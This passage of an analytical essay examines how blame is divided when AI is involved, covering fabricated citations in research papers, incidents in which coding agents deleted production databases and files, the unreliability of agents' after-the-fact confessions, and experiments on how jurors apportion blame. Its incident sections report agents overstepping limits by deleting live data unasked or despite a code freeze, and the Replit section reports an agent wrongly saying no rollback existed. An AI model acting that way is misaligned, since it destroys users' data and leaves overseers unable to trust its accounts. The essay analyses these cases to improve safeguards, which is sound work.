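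The *Journal of Medical Ethics* had already retracted another paper, on AI in the pharmaceutical industry, on May 28, 2026. Its only author was a high school student (Retraction Watch, 2026). The journal found that the student had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified them. Unlike the explanation in the Enhanced Games case, this one accounts for the false references, because a model asked to find sources may invent some. The student did not answer reporters who asked how the references had ended up in the paper.

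The paper had one author, so nobody else shared responsibility for writing it. The journal's responsibility is less clear. The notice also cites "evidence of peer review manipulation", which in other cases has meant that authors supplied fake reviewers. The publisher, BMJ Group, declined to explain, so readers can't tell whether an honest reviewer missed the false references or the paper never had a proper review. The student, who agreed to the retraction, was the only one to face a public consequence.

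Authors' explanations can also fail when someone checks them. A librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a paper on bowel surgery did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong list. She then supplied a second list, which also included non-existent sources, and finally a third with real ones. A draft saved before submission would be better evidence than any of the three lists.

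### How many papers contain fabricated references

Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, began counting false references after nearly publishing one. In a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, he told 林 (2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every citation. After several rounds of revision, a journal editor questioned one of them. It was a false reference that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed.

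In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues examined papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They compared each reference's identifier with the title and authors given in the paper, filtered out harmless mismatches, and searched four databases for the rest. They called a reference fabricated if none of the four had it, and recorded an ordinary error if they found the work under a different identifier. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces one of their examples, a garbled title about depression in young adults with intellectual disabilities that clearly corresponded to a real paper.

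Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the detection system's precision as 91%, so about one in eleven flagged references may have been a false alarm.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the yearly figures for Topaz's audit. The table lists them beside the rates Zhao and colleagues estimated from unmatched titles, but those rates have a different denominator.

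| Audit | Papers covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz | PubMed Central, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 papers |
| Topaz | PubMed Central, 2025 | 1 in 458 papers |
| Topaz | PubMed Central, first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 papers |
| Zhao | arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% of references |
| Zhao | bioRxiv (biology preprints), August 2025 | 0.21% of references |
| Zhao | SSRN (social science preprints), August 2025 | 1.91% of references |
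| Zhao | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% of references |

The audits' results differ more than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central took in 8,140 hallucinated citations in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz found in just over three years. This is partly because Topaz checked only open-access papers and only references with an identifier, so his count leaves out invented references without one. Zhao's method catches those, but its estimate also includes the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. I would trust Topaz's audit more for deciding which papers to correct, and Zhao's more for the size of the problem.

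Neither audit proves that AI caused the rise. Topaz told 林 that companies selling ready-made papers and changes in how journals index and review papers probably contributed too. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models. They found most of the increase came from papers with a few false references among many real ones, not from a small number of papers full of false references.

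Retractions are a poor guide to fabricated references because so few of the affected papers are retracted. When Topaz's team did its audit, journals had corrected or retracted only about 45 of the 2,810 papers it identified (1.6%).

### Whether the rate is now falling

There are signs that the problem may be easing. On November 28, 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". OpenAI had said in 2025 that GPT-5 produced fewer fake citations than its earlier models, according to Information for Practice's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*. But neither a headline nor a model's performance in tests shows how often published papers contain fabricated references.

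The counts that extend into 2026 were still rising, though Topaz's covers only the first seven weeks of that year. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, used manual checks and found three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These are small numbers from one conference. Biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so any improvement from newer models would take months to show up in journals.

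### How copying hides the origin

An author can cite a non-existent paper without using AI, by copying the reference from someone else's list. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a false reference that looked like a typical hallucination and listed real researchers as authors. Papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had cited it. Google Scholar had created an entry for it, as it does for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists.

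An author who checks such an entry in good faith by searching for its title finds a result and may conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Their own count would miss a fabrication that enough people copied, because they accept a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing the same title.

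When an author copies a false reference from an earlier paper, the investigator has two origin steps to consider. The first is where the reference entered the literature, and the second is where the author copied it. The second author is at fault for citing something they hadn't read, but it would be a mistake to blame their chatbot.

### Bans, caps and rejections

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for submitting work with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, gave hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model as examples, 404 Media reports. After the ban, a reputable venue must accept the authors' papers before arXiv will take them. The penalty applies to all listed authors, according to Economist Writing Every Day. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal,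 The Next Web reports.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Submissions had doubled in two years (Gault, 2026), and in October arXiv also limited each author to two a month (Gooding, 2026). It still received 42,000 new papers that month (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

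ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, told authors submitting to its 2026 meeting that they were responsible for whatever a language model contributed, and that it could reject a paper without review for false content or undisclosed use of a model. Such a rejection affects every co-author but, unlike arXiv's ban, leaves them free to submit other work.

Some critics want journals to go further. Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference and treat the fabrication as misconduct, 李 and 梅 report. Leiter proposes that journals share a five-year blacklist. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automated checks before peer review, and to correct or retract papers whose conclusions depend on false references. Their proposal is better suited to papers with one false reference among fifty, particularly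 if the author copied it from an earlier paper. It would also give publishers a defined check to perform, so they would clearly share the fault for a failure like the one in Hong Kong.

### Whether every author should answer equally

Suppose a paper has 100 authors and one of them lets a chatbot format the references. Under arXiv's rule, all 100 could be banned from submitting for a year, including someone who only calibrated an instrument. In the Hong Kong case, the ban would have covered the four authors who gave advice and helped with data, as well as the student and Yip.

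One reason for such a rule is that all the authors take credit for the paper, and outsiders can rarely tell who did what. Moderators can apply it without an investigation, just as judges can sanction whoever signed a filing without reconstructing how it was drafted. The rule also gives every author an incentive to make sure someone has checked the references. This incentive matters most in small teams, since Zhao and colleagues find much higher rates of hallucinated citations in papers with one or a few authors than in those with many.

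In a large team, though, the rule can't realistically make everyone check. A hundred people looking up the same sixty references would waste a lot of time, and each has good reason to assume that somebody else has done it. Equal punishment then falls mostly on people who had no assigned duty to check and no particular reason for suspicion. They are accountable for the paper, and retracting it is fair because its references are unreliable whoever added them, but a personal ban treats them as if they were at fault.

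Contribution statements, in which authors list who did what, could help journals assign fault for fabricated references. The most common scheme, CRediT, has 14 roles, including supervision and writing the first draft, but none for checking references. Journals could add one and ask who did the final check. Editing records could show whether the reference list changed afterwards.

Authors write their own contribution statements, so a senior researcher could assign the risky job of checking references to a student and escape blame. The corresponding author should therefore remain responsible for making sure the check took place. ArXiv could still ban all authors at first, then lift the ban on appeal for those whose contribution statement, published before anyone found the error, gave the job to someone else. Authors could not appeal on this ground if the statement named nobody.

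## Software incidents: how damage by coding agents is explained

Contribution statements record who did what and are written before anyone has found an error. Software companies more often work out who did what after a failure, in a document called a *postmortem*. They now have a new kind of failure to explain, because coding agents, which write software and run commands, can delete a company's data before anyone notices that the deletion has started.

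### The blameless postmortem

A postmortem usually begins with a timeline of what happened, when people noticed and what they tried. It then lists the contributing factors, which are the conditions that let the failure happen or spread. It ends with corrective actions, each assigned to someone. A *blameless* postmortem names conditions instead of a culprit. If an engineer typed the wrong server name, for example, the team writes that the live and test servers had nearly identical names and that the command required no confirmation.

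John Allspaw, then an executive at the marketplace Etsy, helped to popularise blameless reviews of software failures with a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. He argued that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that would explain a failure, so the company can't prevent the next one. He also thought that an engineer's action usually made sense to the engineer at the time, and that the investigator should find out why. An AI model has no job to lose, so the argument about punishment doesn't apply to it, but it still applies to the engineer who gave the model its permissions and who may prefer to blame the agent.

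Safety research offers another reason to look beyond a single culprit. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises several theories of accidents. In Nancy Leveson's theory, accidents happen when a safety constraint is missing or nobody enforces it. Erik Hollnagel's theory is that ordinary variations in several parts of a system can combine to cause a failure even though no single part has broken.

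Some critics think blamelessness is unrealistic. The incident consultant J. Paul Reed argues that people blame by reflex, so teams should admit the tendency and correct for it. Another objection is that a list of neutral conditions can hide a decision that someone should answer for, such as a manager's choice to skip a review. Such a list also doesn't show which factor mattered most. The company that writes the postmortem usually decides what it includes and who may read it.

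Amazon's online shop, which had four serious outages in one week in early 2026, is an example of the last problem. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting listed "novel GenAI usage" among the contributing factors. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) says the *Financial Times* found that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had disappeared from the note before the meeting.

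Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. A blameless postmortem would list the failure to update the wiki, the tool's inaccurate advice, the engineer's reliance on it, and the systems' failure to contain the error. Amazon's public statement mentions all four but treats only the last as the cause.

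### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data.

Press reports disagreed about even these basic facts. The ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor as a Railway product, while *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes it as operated by Anthropic. Cursor belongs to neither company. The statements of the companies involved are better evidence, although each company had a reputation to protect.

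PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long post the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, together support this sequence:

1. Crane created an access token, a kind of password for programs, to add and remove web domains on Railway. The token stayed in a file that the agent could read.
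2. The token gave access to everything in the account, including the live data.
3. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
4. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it found the token and sent Railway a request to delete a storage volume.
5. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it instructions, carried out the request immediately. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.
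6. The backups attached to the volume disappeared from view as well.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens were all "effectively root", meaning they could do anything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that it didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, while Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do, for instance by letting it only change domains.

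They also describe the backups differently. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and says his most recent usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. The recovery supports Railway's account on this point. On Sunday Crane said that he had his data back and that Railway had restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive finding out.

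That makes the long outage harder to explain. In his original post, Crane says he alerted the same chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories and emails. The agent caused the deletion, but if the restoration itself took half an hour, most of the disruption probably came from Railway's delay in getting the case to someone who knew how to use the disaster copies.

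Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay. Another post by Abdelwahab, written before the incident, describes how Railway delays volume deletions by default. So Railway had recognised the danger of instant deletion but left the old part of the API without that protection. That makes it hard for the company to argue that the damage was unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted what this agent would do.

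Crane calls the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure, but he doesn't list PocketOS's own part in it. The company had left a powerful token where the agent could access it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report contains no reply from either. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that would destroy a live system. Cursor's logs might show whether the guardrail was switched off, failed, or didn't recognise a web request to Railway as destructive, and the missed check would be in a different place in each case.

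Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion, including deletions of backups, by 48 hours. This fix doesn't require knowing why the agent deleted the volume, and it would work equally well if a tired engineer made the same mistake.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In the next case, Amazon employed the engineers, made the coding agent and ran the servers. In mid-December 2025, a system that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending went down for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a *Financial Times* report, relies on four unnamed people, who said that engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make changes and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the engineers hadn't required a second person's approval, though they normally would.

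Amazon soon published a rebuttal that attributed the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It had already told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper had reported the excessive permissions. They disagree mostly about whether to call Kiro's action or the permissions the cause.

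Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, which shows that the permissions were a cause. But Kiro's decision was also a cause under the but-for test, because the outage would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a milder repair. To show that the AI made no difference, Amazon would have to argue that an engineer working by hand would probably have deleted the environment too. It told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Figures would have helped, because an agent and an experienced engineer with identical permissions may use them very differently.

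The phrase "user error" also puts the focus on the engineer. Yet Amazon was responsible for its own access controls, and it responded by changing company procedure to require peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone because an engineer absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on a product Amazon sells.

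In its rebuttal, Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Someone who read only the rebuttal could easily have concluded that there had been no second event.

Amazon holds internal reviews, which it calls Correction of Error, and it wrote a postmortem for the December outage. But outsiders have to weigh the accounts of anonymous employees against the account of the company that sells the tool. A published timeline showing who or what issued each command would resolve most of the disagreement.

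### 48,000 files and a Windows shortcut

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September 2026 a developer lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. No hosting company was involved. The article's source was a Reddit post that the poster later deleted.

According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises TechRadar's report, the agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. Its tasks included rebuilding a testing environment. The test folders contained *junctions*, which in Windows make a folder stored in one place also appear in another. The agent's deletion went through the junctions into the live working files and damaged the database in which Git, a program that tracks changes to code, kept the project's history.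 The developer had no remote copy.

This could have happened with Windows working as intended. A junction lets programs open the linked folder as if it were an ordinary one. Some deletion commands remove only the junction, but others follow it and delete the files in the linked folder. The summary blames the AI for treating the junctions as real folders, but that could have happened in at least two ways. The model might have listed the linked files and deleted them, or it might have issued a single command to empty the test folder, and that command followed the junctions. In the second case, the model's error was not checking for junctions first, a mistake a hurried human programmer could easily make.

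Hollnagel's theory fits this case well. Junctions, deletion commands and test folders are all routine, and the harm came from combining them. A reviewer might not have seen the danger in the command either, unless they knew about the junctions. A copy of the project on another machine would have prevented most of the loss, whichever explanation is right.

### Replit's deleted database

The best-known early case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from conversational instructions. SaaStr says that after nine days the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent still had direct access to the data, so nothing enforced his instruction.

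The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered databases.

Sources explain the agent's false statement differently. SaaStr describes it as part of an attempt to conceal the damage. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The statement could be concealment only if the model had information that rollback was possible. If the model did not receive the documentation, the statement looks more like the plausible guesses that Kalai and colleagues describe. An execution trace would show which documents the model had, but Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

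Masad quickly accepted responsibility. He called the deletion unacceptable, promised to separate test databases from live ones, and said Replit would refund Lemkin and conduct a postmortem, according to NDTV. He did not try to determine whether the user or the model was more at fault. Separating the databases was more useful to other customers than settling that question, because it would protect them if another agent ignored an instruction.

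### What each party did

The table lists what each party in the four incidents did or failed to do. An asterisk marks facts supported by a published command or document, and everything else is based on someone's account.

| Incident | User | Model | Maker of the coding tool | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Left an account-wide token where the agent could read it | Sent the request to delete the volume* | Cursor's guardrails did not stop the request | Railway's API deleted the volume without a delay |
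| Kiro | Let the agent act without a second approval | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Amazon made Kiro ask for authorisation by default | Amazon gave the engineer's role too much access |
| 48,000 files | Kept no remote copy | Deleted files through junctions | Anthropic's part is unknown | Windows junctions led to the live files |
| Replit | Relied on an instruction to enforce the freeze | Deleted the database and wrongly ruled out a rollback | Replit gave the agent access to live data, but documented a rollback feature* | Replit also hosted the database |

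Only two entries have an asterisk. The PocketOS command is the strongest evidence because Crane and Railway both published it, and Railway's servers received it. Some of the other entries are still fairly reliable. Railway admitted, against its own interest, that its API had no delay. Crane and Railway also agree about what the token could access, though they disagree about whose fault that was. The Reddit post gives exact figures for the number of files and the time taken, which suggests that the developer was reading from a log, but exact figures are also easy to invent.

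These accounts barely mention the companies that make the models. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Anthropic could reasonably say that it doesn't control which access tokens a customer leaves exposed. But a model that is more likely than its rivals to delete things without asking would be a worse product, and single incidents can't show whether Claude is more likely to do so.

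### Confessions written by agents

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction never to guess, and wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing", and many news reports repeated it as a confession.

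When a model explains its actions afterwards, it generates new text from whatever is in the conversation, which usually includes its instructions, the commands it sent and their results. It can therefore summarise what it did, as a person reading the same transcript could. The conversation doesn't record the computation that led the model to choose one command over another, so any account of its reasons is a reconstruction. A question that implies wrongdoing also makes the model likely to apologise.

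Experiments have found such reconstructions to be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Newer models may describe themselves more accurately, but a reader can't tell from a coding agent's confession alone whether it is accurate.

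The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers that some details of the case came from the chatbot itself. Records could confirm only some of the claims in the agent's confession. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a complete trace would show whether it had. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. No log can fully confirm a guess, but anything the model wrote about its plan before sending the command would be better evidence than a later explanation.

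The confession also overstates the case against the agent. It quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted a Railway volume through a web request, which is not a Git command, so it did not break the rule as written. In the confession, the agent argues that deleting a volume is far worse than the commands the rule mentions. That is a fair interpretation of the rule's purpose, but a developer who wanted to know why the rule failed would learn more from its wording, which left out the kind of action that caused the damage.

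In a July 2026 case, other evidence explains the deletion of a database better than the confession does. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026), a Russian trade press article based on a Reddit post, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands. The agent used Prisma, a conventional tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the database's design. Prisma does this with a *shadow database*, a disposable copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

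All 22 tables lost their contents. The agent then stopped work, told the developer that the database was gone, and took the blame. The warning was valuable because it let the developer start recovering data immediately. The admission of blame adds nothing to the explanation that the command caused the loss, which anyone could confirm by running the command against a scratch database. The damage also supports this explanation, since the two tables that vanished completely were the two that Prisma's outdated rebuilding instructions didn't mention.

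Madden (2026) of Prisma wrote in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published the same day as the article, that such deletions "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools. He was promoting a new version of Prisma without a shadow database or reset command, so he had a commercial reason to say that redesigning the tool would solve the problem, but he was also conceding that his company's earlier design had been dangerous. SecurityLab puts more weight on the permissions, because the developer had let the agent run destructive commands on live data without isolation or confirmation. The wrong address, the automatic wipe and the permissions were all necessary for the loss.

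An agent's confession can also distort how people assign fault. A long apology makes the agent look like a culprit, but blameless postmortems are meant to avoid singling one out, and the agent can't repair or pay for anything. Crane used the confession mainly as evidence against Cursor, whose guardrails had failed to stop the agent. A hosting company could use the same text to argue that its API had merely carried out the agent's request. The confession supports both arguments equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them.

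### What collections of incidents add

Collections of incidents might show which failures recur, but they share the weaknesses of their sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that summarises news reports with AI. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss. The entry is dated April 27, a day after Crane announced that he had recovered the data. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the dispute was about an engineer whose role granted too many permissions. The monitor states that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page is more cautious, saying only that the agent "reportedly" deleted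 the PocketOS database.

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without an attacker being involved. Cyera sells software for monitoring AI agents and controlling their access to data, so it benefits when companies worry about such cases. The cases may still be real, and a large set could show how accidents happen. But the count includes only incidents that came to light and that Cyera chose to include. Nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely, and it can't show whether agents delete more data than people do.

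Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations respond to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. These collections cover AI incidents of every kind, only some of which involve coding agents. A language model extracted the reported responses, and the researchers could classify 6,893 of the entries. They added four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. Together, these four made up 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the collection, but most of those labels may not be denials.

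The study also draws on a theory of crisis communication that sorts public responses into denying, diminishing and rebuilding. Masad's apology and refund were an attempt to rebuild. In its rebuttal, Amazon denied that AI was the cause and diminished the outage by stressing how few customers it affected. Crane's post was an accusation by an injured customer who had already contacted lawyers. These motives are a reason for caution in treating any such statement as a finding about cause.

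Each entry in the study relies on one media article, and the researchers did not check whether organisations carried out the measures they announced. A promise to conduct a postmortem therefore counts as a response even if the postmortem never appears.

All these collections over-represent dramatic failures. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and a deleted database makes a better story than a subtle error that a colleague finds three months later. A company can also keep an incident quiet if it affects only its own systems, as Amazon might have done if employees had not talked to a newspaper. The collections help identify safeguards that were missing in case after case, such as a delay before permanent deletion. They are much less useful for estimating how often the model, the user or the infrastructure was at fault, because each entry repeats whichever explanation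 reached the press.

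## Experiments on how people divide blame between a human and an AI

A real incident happens only once, so nobody can see how much blame the engineer would have received for the same deletion if no AI had been involved. Researchers can approximate that comparison in experiments by giving different people the same story with one part changed. Most of these experiments use *vignettes*, short written scenarios in which something has already gone wrong.

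### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented malpractice suits. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. One version left out AI. In the others, an AI either found the problem or missed it too, and some of these versions gave the AI's error rate.

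In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed. When the story contained no AI, 56% of jurors sided with the patient. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Some of the jurors who read that both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed also learned the AI's *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Only a third of them sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people who aren't told an AI's error rate treat it as "magic" that never makes mistakes. That would explain why jurors punish a radiologist for disagreeing with a correct AI, but it explains this result less well. If jurors had thought the AI infallible, its all-clear should already have given the radiologist a strong excuse. They may instead have inferred from the error rate that such bleeds are hard to see.

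Bernstein's group then varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The radiologist who read the scan twice had been wrong both times, but jurors may have taken the independent first reading as a sign of care. The experiment did not test whether reading twice finds more bleeds, so the practice could lower a hospital's legal risk without helping patients. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that the benefit is also unknown when the AI misses the abnormality.

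### Hindsight bias

All of these jurors knew the bleed was there. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits, as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

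A correct warning from an AI could strengthen this bias by suggesting that the abnormality was easy to find. But the warning also gave the radiologist a reason to look again, so some of the extra blame may be deserved. Bernstein's design can't separate the two effects, because every version ends in harm. Researchers could separate them by asking some jurors to judge the radiologist's decision before telling them what happened to the patient.

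Judges may have the same bias about false citations. Judge Rankin already knew the cases were fake when he concluded in *Wadsworth* that a glance would have raised suspicion, although the warning signs he listed were visible beforehand.

### Doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied a treatment decision instead of a missed finding. In the scenario, a doctor gives a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, and the patient is harmed. The hospital's AI had recommended either the dose the doctor chose or the other one. The participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

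The table arranges the American averages by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Ratings rose by 0.42 points when the AI agreed with the doctor, whichever dose the doctor gave, and by 0.29 points when the doctor gave the standard dose. Both effects are modest, and the first is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The German physicians relied on the AI more heavily, and rated a nonstandard dose it had recommended about as highly as the standard dose. Their opinions matter because German courts rely on medical experts, not juries, to judge whether a doctor was careless.

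In the American results, a doctor who followed unusual advice from an AI scored about the same as one who rejected it and gave the standard dose. These results don't support some legal scholars' prediction that doctors would risk more liability by following such advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults.

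### Drivers who share control with a car

The best-known earlier experiments concern cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described to participants crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other monitoring and able to intervene. If only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine.

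The result changed when the driver made a mistake and the monitor failed to correct it. In the first study, 786 people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility. A machine that drove badly was rated 68 if another machine was monitoring it and 57 if a human was. Whether a party was driving or monitoring mattered much less. Across five studies, being the monitor rather than the driver changed a party's rating by between −7 and +2 points.

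The gap between human and machine varied, though. In the largest of the five studies, with 2,000 participants, it was only 2.6 points. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also cite studies from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed the automated vehicle more than the human.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested a case closer to Elish's moral crumple zone. According to TU Delft, where the researchers ran the project, participants recognised that drivers find it hard to take over suddenly from a system that has been driving, but still blamed the driver most.

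### AI models as teammates and agents

People also tend to hold the human responsible when they don't know who made the mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 302 people imagined processing bank loans with a partner and then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants. Nothing in the scenario indicated which of the two was at fault. Those with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100, compared with 40.8 for those with a human partner, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations.

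Three further studies, with 296 to 602 participants each, found gaps of 9 to 14 points, or 0.40 to 0.71 standard deviations. The gap appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. They did not register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the repeated result makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

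Carro and Lagnado varied how much freedom an AI had in a story where it hacks bank accounts to make money. About 50 people read each version. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose the method, the user got 50 and the AI 74. The scores hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal, so blame seems to depend most on who chose the harmful method. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI had been for doing the same thing.

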